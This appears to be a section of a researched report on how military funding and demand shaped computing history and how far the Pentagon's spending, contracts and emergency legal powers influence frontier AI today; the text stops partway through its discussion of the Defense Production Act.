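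By a common estimate, Germany's V-2 rocket programme cost half a billion dollars, a quarter as much as the Manhattan Project, and Germany's economy was much smaller than America's. Germany could have used the engineers, factories and materials to build fighter aircraft, which it badly needed. The war sped up rocketry, but other countries gained most from it. The United States took von Braun, much of his team and most of the remaining rockets. According to Ruttan, American work on missiles and satellites in the early post-war years relied almost entirely on them.

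## What military money did for computers, 1940 to 1993

Computing is the closest precedent for frontier AI. Armed forces paid for many of the first electronic computers, and the US government, including NASA, bought nearly all of the first microchips. Government money made the most difference in this early period, when nobody else was ready to pay. As civilian sales grew, governments became minor customers.

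### Three wartime machines

In the 1930s engineers could build calculating machines from relays, the electromagnetic switches used in telephone exchanges. Vacuum tubes switched far faster because they had no moving parts, but they burned out, and most engineers doubted that a machine with thousands of them would run long enough to be useful. During the Second World War, people in Britain, the United States and Germany proposed building one.

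Britain was the first to put an electronic computer to work. The German high command enciphered its teleprinter messages with a device made by the Lorenz company, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to test a huge number of possible settings for each message. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer who had used vacuum tubes in telephone equipment, offered to build a machine with more than 1,500 of them. Bletchley's leaders were sceptical, so his laboratory went ahead without waiting for them. The first Colossus was running by February 1944, about a year after he proposed it, and Bletchley had ten by the end of the war. The government then dismantled most of them and concealed their existence until the 1970s, so outsiders could not study the design or improve on it. Max Newman, who had led the section that used Colossus, brought some of the knowledge to Manchester University, where he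 helped start computer research and engineers ran the first stored program in 1948.

The US Army wanted a faster way to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim at each range. In 1943 it agreed to pay the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, a machine with about 18,000 vacuum tubes. Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) puts its cost at $750,000. ENIAC started work in late 1945, a few weeks after the war ended. Its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

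ENIAC did nothing to win the war, but it influenced later computers far more than Colossus did, largely because the army let people learn from it. In October 1945 the army's ballistics laboratory discussed declassifying ENIAC's logical design once the machine worked. Staff had to rewire ENIAC for each new problem, but by then its builders and the mathematician John von Neumann had planned a successor that would keep its instructions in memory, where a user could easily change them. Von Neumann's report on this idea circulated so widely that, as Mowery recounts, army lawyers ruled that nobody could patent its basic contents. Most later computers follow the same plan.

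Konrad Zuse, a German engineer, began building computers in his parents' Berlin flat before the war, mainly with money from family and friends. His Z3, which he finished in 1941 with some help from a state aviation institute, used about 2,000 relays and followed programs punched into old film. His friend Helmut Schreyer proposed an electronic successor. By Zuse's later account, officials refused because it would take two years or more and they expected to have won the war by then. Bombs destroyed the Z3 in 1943. Zuse also built machines with a narrower purpose for the aircraft maker Henschel, which used them to calculate corrections to the wings of glide bombs.

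All three countries were at war, so war alone can't explain why their machines had such different fates. Flowers had a customer with an urgent problem that only a very fast machine could solve, and an employer willing to take the risk. Schreyer proposed a general-purpose machine to a government that expected a short war. The basic ideas also predated the war. At Iowa State College, John Atanasoff had built most of an electronic calculator by 1942 with a small research grant, then left it unfinished to do war work for the navy. The war made two governments willing to pay for electronic computers on a scale that no university or company had attempted, and probably brought the computers forward by some years. How much other engineers benefited depended on what each government let them see afterwards.

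### SAGE and the computer industry

Military funding for computers was steady during the Cold War, as it had not been during the Second World War. At least 19 government-funded projects produced electronic computers in the United States between 1945 and 1955. Mowery cites figures showing that federal money paid for 59 per cent of computer research at seven large companies, including IBM and General Electric, from 1949 to 1959.

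The largest project was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the US Air Force built to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radars on land, at sea and in the air sent their readings to 23 direction centres. At each centre a computer combined data from more than 100 sources and displayed the aircraft on screens, so operators could identify them and guide fighters toward any that were hostile. A second computer stood by in case the first failed.

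SAGE depended on Whirlwind, a computer that its original sponsor, the US Navy, had been about to abandon. In 1944 the navy commissioned a flight simulator from MIT, where Jay Forrester turned the project into a general-purpose computer fast enough to respond to events as they happened. He had planned to spend $875,000 in total. By 1949 Whirlwind was taking nearly 65 per cent of the navy research office's mathematics budget, and the office planned to cut the computer's funding from $1.15 million a year to $250,000. The Soviet atomic test that year made air defence urgent, and the air force took over most of the cost. The National Research Council puts total spending on Whirlwind at about $17.4 million.

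Forrester's team also developed magnetic-core memory, which stored data in tiny magnetic rings. It was faster and more reliable than the alternatives and remained the main form of computer memory until 1973. MIT earned $25 million in royalties from sales outside the government.

SAGE was a poor bargain as a defence system. It cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion, and when the air force completed it in 1963, the main threat came from missiles, which it could not stop. But it benefited IBM, which built 56 computers for the project and earned more than $500 million, about 4 to 6 per cent of the total cost. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on SAGE. Air force contracts, mostly for SAGE, brought in over half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing in the 1950s, according to Noble in *IBM Research Center*.

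Commercial computing took both technology and people from SAGE. IBM applied what it had learned from SAGE to SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964, which similarly had to keep one shared record up to date for users far apart. The Systems Development Corporation, a non-profit spun off from RAND to write SAGE's software, had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963. About 6,000 of them had left for other employers by then, and the corporation had a policy of not matching higher salaries elsewhere.

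SAGE only partly explains IBM's success. Burroughs and RCA also worked on it, and neither came close to IBM's later position. Mowery points to the sales force and factories IBM had built up over decades of selling office machines. Those advantages mattered more once businesses started buying computers. IBM decided to develop its 650 computer on a forecast of 250 sales, 50 of them to the government, and sold 1,800. By 1966 federal agencies had no more than a tenth of the computers in the country. The National Research Council observes that the Cold War had little influence on telephone technology, because AT&T, the national telephone company, did most of the research for civilian purposes. AT&T still installed a commercial digital transmission system in 1962. A company with a large, secure income could develop advanced electronics without the armed forces as its main customer.

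### How the first buyer made chips cheap

A transistor is a small electronic switch made from a semiconductor such as silicon. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors on one piece of material. Private companies, rather than the armed forces, invented both. According to *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper (Slomovic 1988), AT&T's Bell Laboratories made the first transistor in 1947 and told the military only a week before telling the public, because it feared officials would classify it. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit in 1958 at his company's expense, though he was aiming at military customers. The army, navy and air force were each paying for other ways to shrink electronics, but none of those programmes produced the chip.

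Their purchases had much more effect. Many early chips cost over $100, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965), and few civilian customers wanted them at that price. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. But in a missile or spacecraft, low weight and reliability were worth the price. In 1962 NASA chose chips for the computer that would guide its Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the air force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile.

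The table combines Slomovic's sales figures with average prices that the economist John Tilton published in 1971.

| Year | Average price of a chip | Total US sales | Federal purchases | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $31.60 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
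| 1966 | $5.05 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $3.32 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The federal share includes NASA and other civilian agencies, so the military share was lower. Electronics World put it at about 65 per cent in 1964. The early shares are also estimates. Another series that Mowery reprints gives the government only 55 per cent in 1965, but every version shows the same steep decline.

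Chip makers cut costs mainly by practice. At first most of the chips on a wafer were faulty, and engineers found the causes one at a time as they made more. Economists call the result a learning curve:

cost = starting cost × (1 − *d*)^*n*

Here *n* is the number of times total output to date has doubled, and *d* is the fraction of the cost saved with each doubling. Tilton estimated *d* at 0.2 to 0.3 for early semiconductors. If *d* is 0.25, ten doublings would cut a $100 cost to less than $6.

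The figures in the table fit his estimate. Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 244 million for all seven years, so cumulative output doubled a little under 12 times. The price fell by about 23 per cent with each doubling. The check is rough because prices can differ from costs and a chip made in 1968 usually did more than one made in 1962.

A company whose chips cost $50 each to make could not profitably sell them to a radio maker who would pay only $5. It had to make tens of millions before the cost fell to $5, and without a customer at the higher prices it would have sold them at a loss for years. The government paid those higher prices, spending about $189 million on chips from 1962 to 1966, roughly 2 per cent of the cost of SAGE. By 1966 the average price had fallen to about $5. The government also required that a second company be able to make each part, which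 spread manufacturing knowledge between rivals.

The government then lost its influence over chip design because civilian demand grew faster than its own. Its purchases rose almost 30-fold between 1962 and 1968, but civilian purchases went from nothing to nearly $200 million, and by 1978 the federal share was 10 per cent. Manufacturers now designed for computer makers and other businesses. Slomovic explains that the armed forces had become awkward customers because they wanted parts that could survive heat and radiation, ordered them in unpredictable quantities, and wanted the same parts for decades. Around 1980 the Pentagon started a programme to catch up with civilian chips, and the programme's budget grew from about $200 million to nearly $900 million. Mowery judges that it failed to meet its objectives, though Slomovic, writing before it ended, reported that it had reached the technical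 goals of its first phase. *The Federal Government Role in the Development of the American Software Industry* (1995) found a similar pattern in software, where defence support was crucial early on and useful ideas later began to flow from civilian companies to the military.

Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, also conclude that military purchases did more for the industry than research contracts. In 1959 the government gave 78 per cent of its semiconductor research money to Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, and eight established makers of vacuum tubes, but new companies, including Texas Instruments, made 69 per cent of sales to the military. The military gave research contracts to companies that looked qualified, but bought from any company that could deliver. Langlois and Steinmueller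 think that without military revenue American firms would have developed transistors at about the pace of Japanese and European ones. Military buyers also steered the industry toward silicon, paying extra for it because it tolerates heat better than germanium, the cheaper material in most civilian transistors. The average price of a silicon transistor fell from $17.81 in 1957 to $0.86 in 1965, partly because of a new manufacturing process that Fairchild had developed with its own money.

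To have the same effect today, a defence ministry would have to find a kind of hardware that civilian customers do not yet buy.

### State ownership in the Soviet Union

The state owned every Soviet computer factory and had good designers. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had a small electronic computer running by the end of 1951, and his BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, could perform about a million operations a second. As in the United States, the armed forces were important customers, and they used computers for missile defence and space flight.

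The Soviet state owned its computer industry but divided the work among several bodies. The Ministry of Radio Industry built large computers, the Ministry of Instrument Making built others for industry, and a third ministry made the electronic components that both needed. The Academy of Sciences had its own institutes. These bodies competed for money and prestige, and produced many machines that could not run one another's programs. Factories met their targets by delivering hardware, so they had little reason to provide software or repairs. Military secrecy made it harder to share designs. Mowery contrasts this with the American armed forces, which spread technical information about computers because they wanted a large industry to draw on.

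In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to replace this variety with one family of compatible computers. Lebedev and others opposed copying an American design, and some engineers preferred a partnership with the British company ICL. Around the end of 1969 officials chose to copy IBM's System/360, which had been on sale since the mid-1960s. They chose it mainly for its software, because a compatible machine could run programs that Western users had spent years writing. Soviet and East European engineers had to work out much of the design from manuals and the few machines they could get. By the time their first models appeared in the early 1970s, IBM had already introduced the System/360's successor, the System/370.

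Many Soviet computer designers later blamed this decision for the decline of their field. It committed them to following IBM a generation behind, but it also gave users many more programs, and poor components and rivalry between ministries had already held the industry back before 1969. The Soviet case counts against the idea that a state can concentrate computing simply by owning it. It also shows the limits of military demand, since no competitive civilian market developed to take over from the military, the first buyer.

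### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Pentagon also paid for research with no immediate use. In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The agency's computing office, which opened in 1962 under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, gave researchers years of support and much freedom. It paid for much of the early work on AI and interactive computers, and for the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The National Research Council credits the office with more influence on computing in the 1960s than any other government agency. Its budget in 1965 was $15 million. In 1969 Congress barred the military from funding research without a direct military purpose. The law was short-lived, but DARPA's managers came under pressure to show quick results.

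In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which tried to combine ambitious research with military products. It aimed to produce machines that could see, understand speech and make plans. Japan had just begun its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason, and American officials feared losing their lead. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the programme, describes Robert Kahn as its visionary, Robert Cooper as its salesman and Lynn Conway as the person who carried it out.

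DARPA presented the plan as a pyramid. Better chips and design tools formed the base. Above them came computers with many processors working in parallel, and then AI software for vision, speech and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules engineers have collected from human specialists. At the top were a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-planning system for the navy. DARPA expected the needs of these applications to drive the research in the lower layers. It asked for about $600 million for the first five years and spent roughly $1 billion on the plan over the decade, in addition to what it spent on other computing research.

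The vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace in 1985 and reached around 20 kilometres an hour two years later, but shadows and changing light caused errors in its vision system. The army had no pressing use for it, and DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but never went into service. The navy had more success and installed parts of its planning system at Pacific Fleet headquarters. The programme's most lasting results were in the supporting technologies, parallel computers and speech recognition.

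The plan required every layer to be ready on time for the one above. But the contractors building the vehicle and the pilot's assistant had demonstrations to prepare, so they used computers already on the market instead of waiting for the programme's new ones. Expert systems worked on narrow problems but became hard to maintain as engineers added rules, and they failed in situations nobody had foreseen. Kahn, Cooper and Conway had all left by the end of 1985. In 1987 a new head of the computing office, who thought little of expert systems, cut AI funding sharply and shifted the emphasis to faster computers. The initiative had faded away by 1993.

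DARPA's management made matters worse, but the larger cause was probably the limits of the available methods, which military money could not overcome. Japan's Fifth Generation project also missed its main goals, and the commercial market for expert systems collapsed in the same period. The research still had value despite the missed deadline. By 1989 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which had received money from the programme, were steering a van with a small neural network. Learning from examples, as that network did, later replaced hand-written rules in most of AI.

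### The claim that one program repaid DARPA

A smaller project, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), had a quick success in war. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States had to move large forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia. Hedberg (2002) writes that Ted Kral, a programme manager at the contractor BBN, thought of using AI to help plan the move, which led to DART. Planners could change which units would travel, when and by what route, and the program simulated the move and showed where ships or aircraft would run short. They could test several plans in the time one had taken before. AAU, an association of American research universities, lists DART among the results of Pentagon research and says the military used it for logistics and supply transport in the 1991 war.

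DART is now best known for the claim that it repaid all of DARPA's previous 30 years of spending on AI. A standard AI textbook attributes the claim to the agency. Hedberg attributes it to Victor Reis, the director of DARPA, and says that the repayment took "a matter of a few months".

Reis was in a position to know what DARPA had spent, but he also had an interest in defending its budget. Testing the claim would require a total for spending on AI research since about 1960, including a large part of Strategic Computing's $1 billion, and an estimate of what the same deployment would have cost with the old planning methods. The claim usually appears without such a calculation. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that planners facing an emergency quickly found a valuable use for research DARPA had already paid for.

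## How far military demand drives AI today

Companies and investors pay for almost all frontier AI development, and the Pentagon mostly adapts the resulting civilian products. In 1962, by contrast, the US government bought every microchip that American manufacturers sold. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, presents its reliance on commercial AI as deliberate policy. In a *Written Statement for the Record* for a House subcommittee, Stanley (2026) wrote that the department must "leverage – not compete with" commercial innovation. By his figures, frontier developers raised over $120 billion in 2025, and private spending on AI infrastructure passed $400 billion.

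### The 2027 request and what Congress did with it

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for much more AI money than before. Its total request was $1.45 trillion. Of this, $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. The largest sums for AI and autonomous weapons were in that uncertain part, as the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) sets out:

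| Item | Request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against them, logistics and training |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centres and chips, mostly government-owned |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| Pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | Quick demonstrations of military AI |
| Total | $102.5 billion | |

The drone money would buy less AI than the heading suggests, because only $4.5 billion of it was for the software and testing that let autonomous systems work together. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists another $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, puts the request for AI and joint command systems at $58.5 billion, including the $46 billion.

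DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" plan for large, secure data centres at several sites and the first supercomputers to fill them. Mother Jones calls a request of this size "additional", but it probably overlaps with the $46 billion, because both would replace the same scattered clusters of chips with government-owned infrastructure. Adding the two would probably count some buildings twice.

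By early December Congress had approved none of this. The House Armed Services Committee left the $350 billion out of its defence authorisation bill, MeriTalk reported, and House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reports that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were still pressing for the full sum in mid-November. A week later the Armed Services Committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, said it was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes him adding that any smaller package would have to cover the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. In December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, conceded that reconciliation was no longer the way to get the money,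 though he still hoped to find another, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

Senate appropriators rescued part of the $350 billion request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the ordinary defence bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows that most of this went to four areas, with $40.6 billion for munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system, $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters and $5 billion for drones and defences against them. That leaves about $8 billion for everything else, so the bill can contain only a small part of the $46 billion for AI infrastructure.

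The drone programme's likely budget is far below the Pentagon's request. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys uncrewed weapons, had $225 million in 2026, and the Pentagon requested about $55 billion for it for 2027, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The Senate bill includes an extra $3 billion for the group, about a twentieth of the request but 13 times the 2026 budget. The House and Senate had until 11 December, when temporary funding was due to run out, to agree on a text, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*.

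Even a large appropriation takes time to turn into hardware. Congress passed roughly $150 billion in extra defence money through reconciliation in 2025. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee also wrote that operations in 2026 had exposed how shallow American munitions stocks were. In this budget, then, a real war has drawn money toward missiles and away from computing. Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warning that without the reconciliation money "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast".

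### Compared with company spending

The four largest American technology companies plan to spend $720–740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026. Using the midpoint,

$46 billion ÷ $730 billion ≈ 0.063.

If Congress had granted the Pentagon's full request for AI infrastructure, the money would have equalled about 6 per cent of what four companies intend to spend in a year. If all of the $8 billion left over in the Senate bill went to AI computing, the share would be about 1 per cent.

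The two sums are not fully comparable. The $46 billion is for a multi-year effort starting in fiscal 2027, while the companies' figure covers one year, so the Pentagon's true annual share would be smaller. But the companies' total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, which makes the Pentagon's share of AI spending look too small. The sums can also overlap, because when the Pentagon rents computing from Amazon, Amazon may build the data centre and count it as its own capital spending.

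### What the Pentagon has bought from frontier companies

The contracts with model developers are even smaller. For comparison, the table also includes Palantir, a data-analysis company that does not train frontier models.

| Date | Supplier | Ceiling | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI | $200 million | Prototypes for combat and office work |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, xAI | $200 million each | Prototypes of AI agents for military tasks |
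| August 2025 | Palantir | $10 billion over ten years | Software and data services for the army |
| From December 2025 | Google, later OpenAI and xAI | Unknown | Models for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform |
| 2026 | Eight companies (see below) | Unknown | Models, chips and cloud services for classified networks |

An agreement's ceiling is the most the government can spend under it, and actual spending may be far lower. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it signed with OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has paid xAI "at least $200 million", but that is also the ceiling of xAI's 2025 agreement, so the magazine may have mistaken the ceiling for the amount paid.

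Even if the Pentagon spent up to the ceilings of all four agreements, the total of $800 million would be less than 1 per cent of what Stanley says frontier developers raised in 2025. No developer would plan its next training run around a customer that small. The Pentagon's largest commitment here is the army's agreement with Palantir, for software that fits AI into military work. Its ceiling is more than ten times that of the other four combined.

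### The January strategy and classified networks

On 12 January 2026 the Pentagon released an AI Acceleration Strategy, which calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. In his memorandum, Hegseth told officials to make the newest models available within 30 days of their public release and to write a right to "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The contract requirement set off the dispute with Anthropic described in "Whether a government can compel AI companies in an emergency".

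The strategy works through seven "pace-setting projects" run by small teams with deadlines. They are modelled on Project Maven, a 2017 effort that used AI to search drone video. One project develops drone swarms that need little human control, and another builds simulations in which officers and machines practise together. GenAI.mil has the most users. Stanley reported 1.2 million of them in May and more than 60,000 AI agents, but only about 30,000 people had received training, and the number of users doesn't show how much work the models do. He also wrote that his office can now award some contracts in 45 days instead of years. None of the projects he describes would train a frontier model. The 30-day rule assumes that companies release new models to the public first and the armed forces adopt them afterwards.

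Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so to run those models there, the developer or its cloud partner has to install a copy on approved servers inside the network. Staff with security clearances then maintain and update it. Anthropic did this early, through a 2024 partnership with Palantir and Amazon. KXXV, a Texas television station, lists eight companies with agreements for classified work: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection AI, a developer of open models. Anthropic is not among them. KXXV's journalist wrote the article with AI assistance and gave no contract values, so the article is weak evidence for the details.

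The Pentagon soon found that it depended on its AI suppliers. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael recalling his alarm during the Anthropic dispute, when he wondered "what if this software went down" or refused a request in the middle of a fight. Chip makers in the early 1960s needed the government's orders more than the government needed any one of them, but the government now needs frontier AI companies more than they need its orders.

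### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has influenced the AI inside weapons more than it has influenced frontier models. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. Software on the drone can recognise the target in the camera image and steer the last few hundred metres without the pilot. To train it, people mark tanks, guns and trenches in recorded video until a model learns to find them. Engineers then shrink the model to fit a cheap onboard computer, and units try it at the front. The new footage shows where the model failed.

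The war in Ukraine produces more drone footage than any company could stage. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered two million hours by late 2024, its founder Oleksandr Dmitriev told Reuters. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Front-line conditions vary too much for this to be a controlled comparison, but the gap is so large that some of the gain is probably real.

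These models are tiny by frontier standards, and training one doesn't require a billion-dollar cluster. The war has therefore advanced this branch of AI quickly but done little for the branch that needs frontier compute. It has also changed what the Pentagon wants. Stanley notes that Ukraine produces millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each, and describes American work that uses combat footage to identify enemy equipment and coordinate swarms.

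### Iran

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began in February 2026. Stanley credits the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. Maven, which Palantir supplies, shows intelligence from many sources on one screen, where officers choose targets and assign weapons. Maven had over 50,000 users by May, and use of AI data had risen eightfold.

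Stanley says in one passage that targeting time fell from days to seconds, and in another that it fell from weeks to hours. He may mean different steps in the process, but he does not say which. Neither figure shows whether the strikes hit the right targets, or how many targets the armed forces could have struck with older methods. Fortune also credits Palantir's platforms with helping the United States and Israel strike thousands of targets in the opening days.

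The best-known claim about a frontier model comes from a court filing in which, according to Mother Jones, Stanley wrote that the Pentagon had used xAI's model Grok to "deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". He was supporting xAI's defense of its right to avoid permitting processes, and he called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He was in a position to know, but he was also trying to show that the company was too important to interrupt.

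No independent evidence of Grok's role has come to light, so for now the claim rests on the word of an official with a stake in the matter. In his own statement to Congress in May, Stanley credited Maven and didn't mention Grok. Both accounts could be true if Grok was one of several models working inside a larger system. "Used" could also mean anything from summarising reports to recommending what to bomb. Records of what officers asked the model and what they did with its answers could settle the matter, but the Pentagon hasn't published any.

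The war did affect policy on autonomous weapons. At a Senate hearing in May, Michael said the Pentagon's directive on them "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. The Cipher Brief reports that he wanted machines that could hunt for mines on their own in the Strait of Hormuz. Companies have little civilian reason to build such machines, so this is a clear case of war steering development.

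### Chinese military purchases

China's armed forces publish some of their tenders, so outsiders can see part of what they want to buy. In a 2025 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were the leading suppliers. But about three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts came from outside the traditional defence sector, and many were young companies. A second CSET study, published in 2026, examined thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years and found demand in almost every area, including command decisions and uncrewed vehicles.

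The Chinese military also seems to be adapting commercial models. Reuters found a dozen tenders from military bodies in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a contractor can build a military product on them without paying the company. Such a contract extends the military use of frontier AI without helping to fund the next model.

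None of this gives a total for military AI spending. The most sensitive purchases are secret, and tenders describe what officers want, which may not be what they get. Stanley cites unnamed experts for an estimate that the Chinese state has put $150–300 billion into energy and computing for AI in recent decades. Even if the estimate is right, it covers industrial policy and cannot be used as a figure for the military budget for AI.

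### Rivalry as a reason for permits, subsidies and lighter rules

Governments can also help AI companies without buying from them, and rivalry with China is one of the most common justifications. Both companies and officials make this argument. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes a "growing chorus" that includes Palantir, the weapons maker Anduril and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which calls for deregulation while putting around $1 billion into defence technology. Marc Andersen, an assistant secretary of the army, wrote in June that the battlefield now begins in mines, factories and data centres.

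Some of this has become policy. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to limit regulation and build data centres faster, and the Pentagon now leases land on its bases to private developers. In the Grok case, the government used a wartime claim to defend a company in a permit dispute. A law passed in 2025 supports up to $200 billion in Pentagon loans to companies that matter for defence, but the $20 billion requested to back more of that lending was part of the stalled package.

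Rivalry can also lead to stricter rules. Export controls cost Nvidia sales in China. The House defence spending bill would require scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026). A provision in the defence authorisation bill would ban Chinese-built components from such sites. The army objected that the ban would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private capital. The ban conflicts with the aim of building quickly, though the same rivalry is used to justify both.

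### Pace or direction

Rivalry has probably affected frontier AI more than military purchases have, because it can influence the four companies' capital spending, which is a much larger sum. If easier permits and lighter rules raised that spending by, for illustration, 5 per cent, the increase would be about $36 billion a year, or 45 times the combined ceilings of the Pentagon's four agreements with frontier developers. The claim that rivalry has sped up AI development is plausible but unproven, because nobody has measured the real effect. It could be close to zero, since the companies expect to sell AI to civilians and would have built most of these sites anyway, and chip shortages and slow grid connections limit construction whatever the rules are.

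There is better evidence that military demand affects the direction of AI development. Military customers have paid for agents that help plan operations, versions of commercial models for classified networks, and targeting systems that tens of thousands of people use. In Ukraine, their demand has led to a kind of drone software that hardly existed before the war. Most of this work changes how people use AI that companies have already developed, and so far it has taken only a small share of those companies' effort.

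The AI Arsenal could make the Pentagon a developer of AI as well as a customer. Its largest centres would train what Stanley calls "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. He says each of these centres would have 100 megawatts of power or more. The minimum is about a tenth of the power of Amazon's campus at New Carlisle. Congress has not yet agreed to pay for the centres.

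## Whether a government can compel AI companies in an emergency

The Pentagon spends too little on frontier AI to dictate terms as a customer, so the government would need legal authority to compel a company that refused. American presidents have taken over private industries in wartime, and whether they could do so lawfully has depended mainly on what Congress had already authorized.

### Radio, railways and steel

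When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, President Wilson ordered the navy to take over commercial radio stations. A 1912 law let him close or use private stations in wartime if the government paid the owners. The navy ran the stations it wanted and shut others down. It also protected manufacturers from patent lawsuits, so they could combine inventions that rival companies had kept apart. Navy leaders hoped to keep control of radio after the war, but Congress refused, and private operation resumed in 1920.

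President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 law that allowed this in wartime. Freight had jammed the lines to the Atlantic ports. His Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran the competing lines as one system, pooling their wagons and cutting duplicate trains. The companies kept ownership, and Congress guaranteed them an income based on their earnings in the three previous years. They got their lines back in March 1920, after federal control had cost the government more than $1 billion. The takeover is the closest American precedent for pooling the chips of rival AI developers without buying the companies. The comparison is limited, though, because a merged AI project would have to keep inventing, while the railways mostly had to continue familiar work.

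In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills. He relied on his general powers as president rather than on a law authorising the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him, partly because Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 and decided against it. Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. The ruling doesn't prevent Congress from authorising a seizure.

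In 1952, the Defense Production Act (DPA) did include a power to requisition property, but Truman had not followed its procedure. Congress let that part of the act expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, so the government can no longer use it to take AI companies from their owners, as Ackerman suggests it could. Other seizure laws remain in force. The Selective Service Act, for example, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods. Its drafters had factories and mines in mind, and it is unclear how the law would apply to a trained model.

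### What the Defense Production Act covers

Three parts of the DPA are still in effect, and only the first could compel an AI company to serve the armed forces. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities. The second provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and the third includes powers to collect information and arrange voluntary agreements.

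A priority order puts the government ahead of a company's other customers for something the company already sells. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that agencies regularly use such orders, including for software. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may refuse an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item or service.

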